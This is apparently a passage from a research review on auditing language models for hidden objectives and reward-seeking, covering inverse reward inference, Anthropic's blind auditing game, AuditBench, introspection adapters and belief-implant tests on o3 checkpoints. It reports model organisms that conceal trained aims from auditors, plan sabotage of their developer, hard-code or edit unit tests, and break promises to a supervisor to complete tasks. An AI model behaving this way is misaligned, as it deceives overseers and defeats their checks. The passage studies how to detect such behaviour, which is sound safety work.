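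A better control would use a reward unrelated to the words' meanings. In the adjective experiment, one could randomly divide the 78 listed adjectives that the model wrote into two groups, so that "pleasant" and "horrible" might both earn 0.5, and train the model on that division. IRL would then receive all the outputs of both models, labelled only by which model wrote them. If the inferred reward matched the random division in sentences about new entities, the information must have come from the policy, because ordinary English would not supply it. Training a second copy with the groups swapped should reverse the result. Running IRL on two sets of outputs from the same model should give an accuracy near 50%.

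### Later work on failures and ambiguity

Two 2025 papers from the same group did label texts by the model that wrote them. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 135 to 410 million parameters against a toxicity classifier. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, one from before RLHF and one from after. They then trained a small network on text embeddings from a separate model to score the later output higher. The standard version used no toxicity labels and classified 77% of 10,000 Jigsaw comments correctly. This is better evidence than the earlier accuracies, because information about toxicity could enter the training labels only through the difference between the model before and after RLHF.

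Their main proposal is to focus on failures, the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second part of the reward model trains only on these pairs, with a stricter loss. This raised accuracy on the Jigsaw comments to 82%. Retraining SmolLM2-360M on the resulting reward lowered its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

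Patel and colleagues also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards with STARC. This method shifts each set of scores to average zero, scales it so that the absolute values add up to 1, and sums the absolute differences between the two sets. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by a shift and a positive scale, and 2 if they are exact opposites. Unrelated scores with bell-shaped distributions would be about 1.4 apart. These are the results for Pythia-410M with the logistic loss, which the paper calls max-entropy IRL.

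| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from the model's own margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failures found using true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The best classifier was further from the true reward than standard IRL was. According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the lowest distance, but in these results the version that uses true labels did. An auditor who had those labels would need IRL much less. Classification accuracy, the main evidence in the 2024 paper, can evidently rise while the recovered reward gets worse.

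A likely cause is that tuned models sometimes write the worse text. When the base model produces something harmless and the tuned model something rude, the base model's text has the higher true reward. A method that treats such pairs as failures and requires the tuned model's text to score higher by a wide margin will push the inferred reward away from the true one. Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints leave fewer possible reward functions. The smaller set can exclude the true reward, so the proof does not support their inference that the distance to the true reward cannot grow.

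In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over the reward weights instead of a single set. They start from a broad bell curve for each weight and update it with successive batches of pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. They count narrowing from batch to batch as a reduction in ambiguity, and if the distribution widens, they look for conflicts in the data. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make a sound reward model less certain but makes one that relies on a shortcut more confident. Finally, they retrain the original model on the average inferred reward and report reductions in toxicity comparable to those from the true reward.

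The narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems, because their calculation treats the weights as independent. Suppose that swearing and insults always occur together in the training texts. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them, and the exact distribution over that split would stay wide however many pairs one collected. The independent approximation can't represent this, so it shows both weights becoming steadily more certain as data accumulate, even though a reward that penalises only swearing would explain the outputs equally well. Texts in which the two occur separately would reveal the split, and so would a setting where the reward for each is known.

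## Training a model on known reward-model preferences and testing whether auditors find them

Anthropic gave human investigators a problem much like inverse reinforcement learning. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues invented a set of reward-model preferences and trained a version of the company's Claude Haiku to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. They then asked teams who didn't know the model's hidden objective to find it. (Samuel Marks is not the Marks who led the word-table study.) In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its data.

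### Fifty-two invented preferences

The study's fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with variable names in camelCase, and answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite teams. They also reward needless decimal places, so the replicated model writes that July has 31.0 days. They penalise some content, such as advice to see a doctor in health answers. Few models would write this way without being trained to, so these preferences are easier to trace to training than a preference for positive words.

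Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict synthetic documents that describe all 52 preferences. Many of these documents cite a fictitious Oxford study. The model then learned to act on most of the preferences. The Anthropic team used imitation of example responses followed by reinforcement learning, while the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO. For each prompt, the replication team sampled six responses, four of them under an instruction to maximise the reward-model score. A classifier counted the applicable preferences that each response followed, and this count was the reward. DPO trained the model to favour the two highest-scoring responses over the two lowest. In the last stage, the model learned not to reveal its aim when questioned.

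Both teams held five preferences out of the second stage. The replication trained on 46 others and removed every example where its classifiers found that a held-out preference applied. The remaining preference of the 52 is presumably the heavy penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, which the concealment stage trained.

### What the held-out preferences can show

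Sheshadri's team tested five trained preferences and the five held-out ones, which the model knew only from the documents. For each, they used 100 prompts where the preference was clearly relevant but clearly inappropriate to follow, such as a request for a hummus recipe. DPO raised the rate of exploitation in both groups, and the concealment training did not lower it again. If the model had learned 46 separate habits, the rate for the held-out preferences should not have changed. The obvious explanation is that the model learned a general rule, to do what reward models prefer, and applied it to the held-out preferences too.

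The rival explanation is that the model is imitating a character. It had read about all 52 preferences, and the documents may have taught it what sort of assistant it is. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training data and the assistant is one of them. On that view, rewarding 46 habits of the assistant in the documents makes the model more likely to simulate that assistant, and so to also show the remaining five habits, even if it has no belief about reward.

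There is good evidence that documents describing a behaviour can lead a model to adopt it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Llama on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4, in which testers had observed odd behaviour. When a prompt told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved the same way, although it had not been rewarded for doing so or shown demonstrations.

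The held-out result also depends on the training method. When the replication team replaced DPO with plain imitation of the high-scoring responses, the model exploited the trained preferences more, but it exploited the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents alone. The team suspects that its filter missed some examples in which a held-out preference applied and the response ignored it. Imitation would teach the model to ignore that preference, whereas the model would learn little from DPO if both responses ignored it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a test on five held-out preferences can produce opposite results depending on how well a classifier cleaned the data.

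Another test used preferences that appeared in none of the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a new preference for bullet points or certain words. It then answered a question about a different article. In the control version, the same kind of preference belonged to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that only picks up suggestions should respond equally in both versions. In the original Claude model, the gap in favour of reward models widened by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it widened only a little, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

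The Claude result is evidence that the model learned more than a fixed list of habits, though the effect is modest at 11 points. It doesn't rule out more general imitation, because a model playing an assistant who exploits whatever reward models like would also pass the test. Calling that an aim or a role makes little difference when predicting behaviour. Højmark and colleagues later tested more directly whether behaviour depends on beliefs, by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

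The general rule may have come from an instruction more than from the reward. In the replication, most responses came from a model explicitly told to maximise its score, and these were probably most of the winners in the DPO pairs. DPO would then have trained the model to write like one with that instruction. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained models on transcripts from a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic, after deleting the instructions and the private reasoning. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the trained models continued with a plan to sabotage the company. The team suggests that training on a prompted model's outputs may have passed on the aim in the prompt.

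A cleaner experiment would attribute half of the 52 preferences to reward models and the other half to another group, for example restaurant critics. It would then train the model on some of the reward-model half, using responses written without any stated aim. If the trained model showed more of the held-out reward-model preferences but no more of the critics' preferences, by far the best explanation would be that it had learned a general rule about reward models.

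### The blind audit

Four teams investigated the Claude model without knowing its aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the aim. The fourth could only query the model through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks said audits of this kind take human teams a few days.

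The audit can't show that auditors must look inside a model to find its aim, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and only one team had neither. The main sources of evidence require different kinds of access.

| Method | Access needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the assistant | Ordinary chat | Odd habits, but the model has learned to deny the aim |
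| Having the model write the user's next turn | Control over the raw text it continues | Information about the preferences in 1.2% of samples |
| Having it complete a text about "the assistant" | Control over the raw text it continues | The same in 11.4% of samples |
| Searching the training data | The data | Documents that describe the preferences |
| Autoencoder features | The model's activations | Features active when the model exploits a preference |

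Only the last of these uses the model's internals. The two text-completion methods work because the model was trained to conceal the secret in the assistant's turns, so it could still reveal it when writing as someone else. Searching the data is even more effective because the documents practically contain the answer, but an ordinary RLHF dataset has no text that lists the reward model's preferences. Even the internal evidence depended partly on the synthetic documents, because the Anthropic team had included them in its autoencoder's training data.

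In the replication, neither text-completion method produced any revelations in 100 samples after the concealment stage. Sampling the user's turn had an original success rate of 1.2%. At that rate, 100 samples would contain no revelations about 30% of the time, so this failure may be due to chance. The other method's original rate was 11.4%, which would give no revelations in 100 samples only a few times in a million, so that method did get worse.

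Sheshadri's team also searched the replicated model's activations for the aim, using a standard autoencoder not trained on the documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn also fired where the model quoted a country's population, added decimals, recommended films or encouraged voting, and on the documents' descriptions of the preferences. The team takes this to mean that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviours.

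The evidence doesn't fully support that reading. The team knew what it was looking for when it picked this feature out of 20, and says it is unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind auditor. The summary describes the feature as related to reinforcement learning, but in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Running the original Llama on the same transcripts would show whether the feature tracks a learned aim or just responds to out-of-place sentences. The general doubts about autoencoder features also apply.

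### Repeating the audit with automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, replaced the teams with a language model that could chat with the Claude model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so agents may do worse on a new case.

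AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled every behaviour in two ways, through documents or example conversations, and then used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was correct.

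With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful addition was a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to complete as raw text, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Adding a vector meant to make the target honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the target then reported faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

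Agents also have to draw the right hypothesis from evidence about a model's internals. One model wrote code that gave hard-coded answers to the test cases of impossible problems. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and never checked for the cheating. The features did help in another case, where the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 with chat alone. With each of two text-based tools, however, it discovered the bias in 15 runs.

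The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weak concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with strong concealment training. Agents using raw-text completion found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour. The Claude model in the 2025 audit had also learned from documents, so it was probably easier to audit than a model that had learned the same aim through reward alone.

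With ten guesses per run, an auditor could name the right behaviour by chance, especially one as common as flattery. One could easily check for this with AuditBench's data by scoring each list of guesses against a different model's behaviour. The original audit also lacked an equivalent safeguard, because it didn't include a model without a planted behaviour to test for false positives.

Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models as controls alongside three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then spent two hours with the results and classified all five correctly. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 times. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

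The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized results across thousands of conversations, because the benign models also misbehaved fairly often. None of the models had learned to conceal anything, so in that respect the task was easier than the 2025 audit.

### Asking a model what it learned

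Before the concealment stage, the replicated model talks freely about reward models. Asked why it gives odds beside percentages, it attributes the habit to biases in the reward models used for RLHF and cites the Oxford study. Sheshadri's team concludes that the model knows its objective, but it may only be repeating what it read. Questioning also drew out such statements after training on the documents alone, before any training to exploit the preferences. In its answer about odds, the model also denies having an explicit rule and calls the habit common among language models.

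A better test of self-report leaves the answer out of the training text. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 fictional decision-makers and gave each one random weights, between −100 and 100, for five attributes of the options they chose between. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. The models were trained to imitate choices, not to earn a reward, but the experimenters knew every weight.

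The team used 5,000 new choices to infer the weights each model had learned, and these correlated with the true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the team then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the same models without fine-tuning correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The team then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the choosers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

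This is the cleanest evidence that a model can report trained-in preferences it has never seen described in words. It is less clear whether the reports reflect how strong each preference is. If the weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that correctly reported only the direction of each preference would reach a correlation of 0.87. Getting the direction right 81% of the time would be enough for 0.54, if errors were equally likely for large and small weights. Correlating the absolute values of the reported and actual weights would settle this.

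Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to models that hide what they learned. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter can then be added to a new model whose behaviour is unknown. An AuditBench agent with access to the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. The paper reports 53% for the next-best method, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for raw-text completion, which would reduce the lead to one point.

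Across 100 general questions, the replicated reward-model exploiter reported 16 of the 52 preferences with the adapter, including one held-out preference, and two without it. But it never reported trying to maximise a reward model's score. This is weak evidence that the model had learned a collection of habits, because the adapter had been trained to report one behaviour per model and not to name a purpose behind several.

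Some of the 16 may be false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often reports behaviours from its own training in models that don't have them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of responses from other misaligned models without that training. Comparing the exploiter with and without the adapter can't reveal these errors, because only one side has the adapter. Counting how many of the 52 preferences the adapter reports when applied to the original Llama would give the number to subtract from the 16.

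## Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

The auditing experiments could not show whether their models had learned a set of habits or a general rule to do what reward models prefer. A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published such a test in July 2026. They ran it on checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning.

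The test is needed because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave differently only when the grader's rewards differ from what the developers want. If the developers want working code and the grader runs good tests, both models write working code. More varied training usually exposes a model that has learned the wrong thing. For example, a classifier that detects pneumonia by recognising which hospital took the X-ray will fail on images from new hospitals. But more varied training doesn't separate these two models, because every task in reward training has a grader, and a model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward on new tasks too.

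### Why reward need not become a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward training generally does not make a model care about its grader. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

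The argument rests on what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, the update after the policy samples an output *y* is proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where *b* is the baseline. The reward only scales the update. The network does not receive it as an input, and the update strengthens whatever computation produced the output. If a model wrote correct code because it knew how to sort a list, reward makes it more likely to sort lists that way again. Nothing in the formula requires the model to represent the reward, let alone to want it.

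In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An algorithm that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does target reward when it acts. But language models are usually trained with policy gradients, so Turner's argument applies to them.

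A model could still learn to follow its grader. If it sometimes works out what the tests will check and gets more reward as a result, training strengthens that reasoning. Højmark's team expects this to happen as reinforcement learning continues, because working out what the grader rewards helps a model score higher under almost any reward function.

The study's definition of reward-seeking allows for Turner's point because it depends on a model's beliefs about its grader, not on how much reward the model gets. The definition covers graders in training, graders in tests and monitors in deployment. It does not distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to avoid modification.

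### Documents that implant opposed beliefs

The team changes beliefs by synthetic document finetuning, the technique that Anthropic's auditing experiment used to teach its 52 preferences. A language model writes articles, memos and forum threads that treat some claim as true. In one fictional screencast script, code with list comprehensions passes 96% of quality checks in training. A list comprehension builds a Python list in one line, whereas a for-loop adds the items one at a time.

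In the main version, one copy of the model trains on documents that are split evenly between describing a grader that prefers comprehensions and describing users who prefer for-loops. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed. Each half of a copy's training set has about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. Both copies then write code for prompts that mention neither preference. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model favours the grader over users.

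The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences. The team checked for such examples because a model might copy the behaviour in them. The same problem complicated the held-out preferences in Anthropic's audit.

Researchers normally mix in ordinary text and put a marker before each synthetic document, so that the model does not bring up the implanted claim everywhere. Højmark's team dropped both safeguards because its early models answered direct questions about the claims correctly but often failed to use the claims when writing code.

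Besides the choice between comprehensions and loops, the study uses the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program fail at once. None of these choices affects whether code is correct in ordinary use, and most programs involve all of them. Neutral choices also make the result less likely to reflect a tendency the model already had, because if a model already tends to write comprehensions, both copies will write them.

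The documents cover four authorities: the grader, which scores code in training; "LLM users", the worldwide community of programmers who use AI assistants; "OpenAI Leadership", which represents the developer; and a fictional European law on code style. The team included the law as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

### Belief transfer

The team first implanted one belief at a time and measured how far the model's style moved. This failed on models it had trained to please a known authority, because their style moved by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

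The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a European regulation that favours comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with European law, so it wrote comprehensions. The team calls this belief transfer. A model that wants to help users could look reward-seeking for the same reason, since it might reasonably assume that users like what graders reward.

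Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference. A simple calculation shows what remains. Suppose the grader's preference moves the log-odds of a style by *g* in the preferred direction, and the users' preference moves them by *u*. With a starting value of *c*, the log-odds are *c* + *g* − *u* in the first copy and *c* − *g* + *u* in the second, so the gap between the copies is

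$$(c+g-u)-(c-g+u)=2(g-u)$$

The starting value cancels, which removes the effect of the model's own coding preferences. But the gap measures only the difference between the grader's influence and the users' influence. A gap near zero may mean that the model ignores both or that it follows both equally. A rising gap may mean that the grader's influence grew or that the users' influence shrank.

One could separate the two influences by training another pair of copies, one in which both authorities favor comprehensions and one in which both favor loops. The gap between these copies would be 2(*g* + *u*), which together with the gap from the first pair would give *g* and *u*. This estimate would be more prone to confounding, because training on 20 million tokens of text praising comprehensions might encourage their use for reasons unrelated to either authority.

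### Measuring the gap in log-odds

The team reports gaps in log-odds because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so the team estimates each rate as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* of *n* programs have the style. A style that never appears in 300 programs therefore gets log-odds of about −5.7.

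The uncertainty intervals account for the limited number of programs but not for random variation between fine-tuning runs, since the team trained each copy only once. In an earlier test on a smaller model, the team repeated one fine-tuning run five times with different samples of documents. The rates ranged from 82% to 88% at an intermediate point and from 82% to 86% at the end. With 200 to 245 programs per run, the sampling of programs alone would produce a range of about 5 or 6 points, so the choice of documents made no visible difference. However, any two of the five runs shared over 80% of their documents, and results from independent sets might differ more.

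### Testing the method on models with a known loyalty

Nobody knows which authority a new model should be expected to favour, so the team built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One favours the grader, one favours users and one favours the leadership. The team put the original model in workspaces where the three authorities had left conflicting requests and told it which one to obey. The team then kept the runs where the model complied, rewrote the reasoning so that the loyalty appeared to be the model's own, and trained on the edited runs. When asked directly whom they served, the three models named the intended authority 99%, 82% and 94% of the time.

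On short Python tasks, the method identified all three loyalties. When the team gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the grader-loyal model wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often in the copy whose grader preferred them. The three style features gave similar results for these models, although each correlation is based on only three pairs of authorities.

The method was less successful with the user-loyal model on the other three sets of tasks, where the model slightly favoured the grader on average. The team attributes this to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome that preference. The gap shrank as the team added training data, and the user-loyal model had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original. This explanation is reasonable, but an auditor who did not know the model's history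 would have concluded that it slightly preferred the grader. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the sign of a single gap.

The fine-tuning also weakened the loyalties it was meant to measure. The three models acted for their intended authority in 67% to 72% of workspace tests before fine-tuning and 37% to 46% afterwards. The later rate was still about three times that for either rival authority.

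### The trend during o3's training

The team then studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's capabilities, which included no safety training. It trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions. The copies wrote code in 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets involve an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team measured only the style of the code.

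Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities (users, leadership and European law) grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
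|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In 20 of the 30 such comparisons from the ten added sets, the value exceeds 0.95. The trend is weakest in agentic coding, where the model edits files to solve exercises from a public benchmark. This is one of the more realistic settings, so the average may overstate how much the change matters in ordinary programming work. The results also come from one training run, and four checkpoints are few for judging the shape of a trend.

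Højmark and colleagues argue that the change is specific to the grader because the comparisons between the other authorities (users, leadership and European law) were flat. This rules out a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents describe, unless the increase raised the influence of all three equally. But the gaps would look the same if the later model's response to all three had weakened equally while its response to the grader stayed constant. For example, the model might have come to doubt that anyone except a grader cares about quotation marks. When the team asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint's ratings were only 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no marked difference between authorities. This counts against the explanation, but the team treats it as weak evidence because a rating given on request may not match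 what the model absorbed in training.

### What the model recalls while it works

When asked, the copies could nearly always say what the grader preferred. They rarely mentioned it while writing code, though later checkpoints did so more often. Among the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning in the ten added task sets, the early checkpoint mentioned an implanted preference in about 1% and the late checkpoint in about 11%.

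A change in recall could produce a trend by itself. Suppose a model uses each style half the time, except when it remembers the grader's preference, which it then always follows. If recall rose from 1% to 11% of samples, the gap between the two copies would grow from 1 percentage point to 11, or from 0.04 to 0.44 in log-odds, even though the model would be no more likely to follow the preference when it remembered it.

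To check this, the team kept only samples whose reasoning included a correct recollection of an authority's preference and no incorrect ones. The average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader comparison. But the filter removed so many samples that only seven or eight of the 14 task sets had data at both checkpoints. In the ten added sets, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples. Those few may be unusual, so the evidence is weaker than the probabilities alone would imply.

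More frequent recall of the grader's preferences may or may not count as reward-seeking, depending on the definition. When a model thinks about its grader more often, its behavior depends more on its beliefs about the grader. The study's data often show this dependence, but not that the model sided with the grader after weighing both views. On the four original task sets, the models almost never mentioned what users, leadership or European law wanted. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks and uses them, without recalling that the leadership prefers double ones. A model that recalls only one side of the conflict might assume that everyone likes what the grader likes, which was also possible in the single-belief experiment.

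The same problem affects the comparisons between the other authorities. If either authority rarely comes up in the model's reasoning, the gap between the two will be small at every checkpoint, so a flat line shows little about how the model treats authorities in general.

In the model organisms, recall of an authority's preferences even depended on loyalty to that authority. After training on a conflict between leadership and European law, the leadership-loyal model correctly reported the law's preference only 27% of the time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. When the team trained the model on the law's documents alone, it was right every time. This makes failed recall hard to interpret, because it may partly result from a lack of loyalty to the authority.

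### Honesty that depends on the grader

The most striking result comes from an experiment that tests honesty instead of code style. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards completing a task by any means and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reverses the two. In the test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it, with about 300 samples in each condition.

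| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds of a broken promise are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a gap of 4.2. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplies those odds by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint.

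The direction of the change helps distinguish following the grader from following the leadership, because the leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. In the second condition, the leadership prefers completion, so a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often, but the late checkpoint became honest. In one sample from the first condition, the model recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the unit tests will fail if it keeps its word, and decides to deceive the supervisor. This transcript was hand-picked, according to the study.

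However, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so the large difference arose because the opposite documents made it honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark's team suspects that documents about honesty make a model more honest in general, regardless of who is said to value honesty.

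This is compatible with a large effect of beliefs about the grader. If the late checkpoint's original rate was also about 87%, the numbers fit a general shift of 2.1 in log-odds towards honesty, plus an equally large shift towards whichever behaviour the grader rewards. The two shifts cancel when the grader rewards completion and add up when it rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may also have believed from the start that graders reward completion, since its training had rewarded it for solving tasks. Documents confirming that belief would then have had little effect.

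A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report, also showed a small difference early and a large one late. This second result matters because the promise test closely resembles situations in the documents, so the model might have matched the description without thinking about its own grader. The study reports the honesty experiment only for the grader against the leadership, at two checkpoints. A useful control would set users against leadership, which would show whether the late checkpoint's honesty depends on the grader in particular or on any authority with strong views about honesty.

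### Models that learned to cheat on tests

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where passing unit tests earned the reward. The models, gpt-oss-120b and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5, both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. Such reward hacking could arise without any belief about a grader, if a model learned that adding a line to skip difficult tests works. That would be a reinforced habit of the kind Turner described.

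On short Python tasks, the gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions, averaged over its three rivals, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. These results fit Redwood's independent impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. The gaps on other tasks and features were also generally larger in the models that cheat. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise tasks, where it almost never used one of the styles.

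Both copies came from the same cheating model and had the same habits. They differed only in what they had read about the grader and its rivals, so a habit of editing tests can't explain the 86-point difference in their use of comprehensions. The result suggests that rewarding the model for passing tests taught it something more general about pleasing graders. An odd result in the recall test also suggests this. When asked what users prefer, the model based on gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases and instead tried to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in hidden instructions, none of which existed.

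The fine-tuning may have weakened the cheating. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited the test file in only 2% of runs, the same rate as the original model. It still passed a deliberately impossible test more often (39% against 16%), by writing code that gave a false answer for that one case. The measurement was therefore taken on a model that still cheated, but not necessarily in the way it had learned.

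These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Turner's argument, which holds that policy-gradient training leaves only useful skills and habits. They do not show that the models are reward optimizers in his sense, because his definition requires a choice between reward and the task itself. A model can use comprehensions and still complete the task, and breaking the promise both completes the task and pleases the grader. The closest case in the study is a prompt with an instruction to give an odd number and a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint answered 4. This was a selected example, and it has the weakness that led the team to implant beliefs through training.

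### Stating the preferences in the prompt

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader and the users want takes much less work than implanting those beliefs. The team tried this on the early and late o3 checkpoints, and both favoured the grader. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 56 percentage points and over leadership by 50. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 69 and 48. The prompt stated both preferences and included an extra instruction to consider them, so forgetting one side of the conflict doesn't explain the result. The evidence from implanted beliefs had not ruled out that explanation.

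But the trend did not appear in the prompt-based tests. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Of the five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint was ahead on two, and they tied on one.

Højmark's team concludes that prompts can detect reward-seeking but cannot rank models by it, partly because the prompt results contradict the expectation that reward-seeking grows during training. That expectation is the hypothesis being tested, so contradicting it doesn't show a fault in the method. The team's other reasons are better. The late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being tested, which makes its choices harder to interpret. It also followed instructions less reliably on IFEval, a standard benchmark unrelated to graders. Even when the team told it outright which authority to favour, its gaps were sometimes smaller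 than the early checkpoint's, so a weaker response to prompts may hide stronger reward-seeking.

Such tests can give unstable results, as they did with GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over the two rivals by 19 and 40 points. When the team added a short piece of metadata prompting the model to think about what the task was testing, the gaps became −9 and −5. In some samples, the model recognised the conflict as a test and deliberately chose against the grader.

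### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

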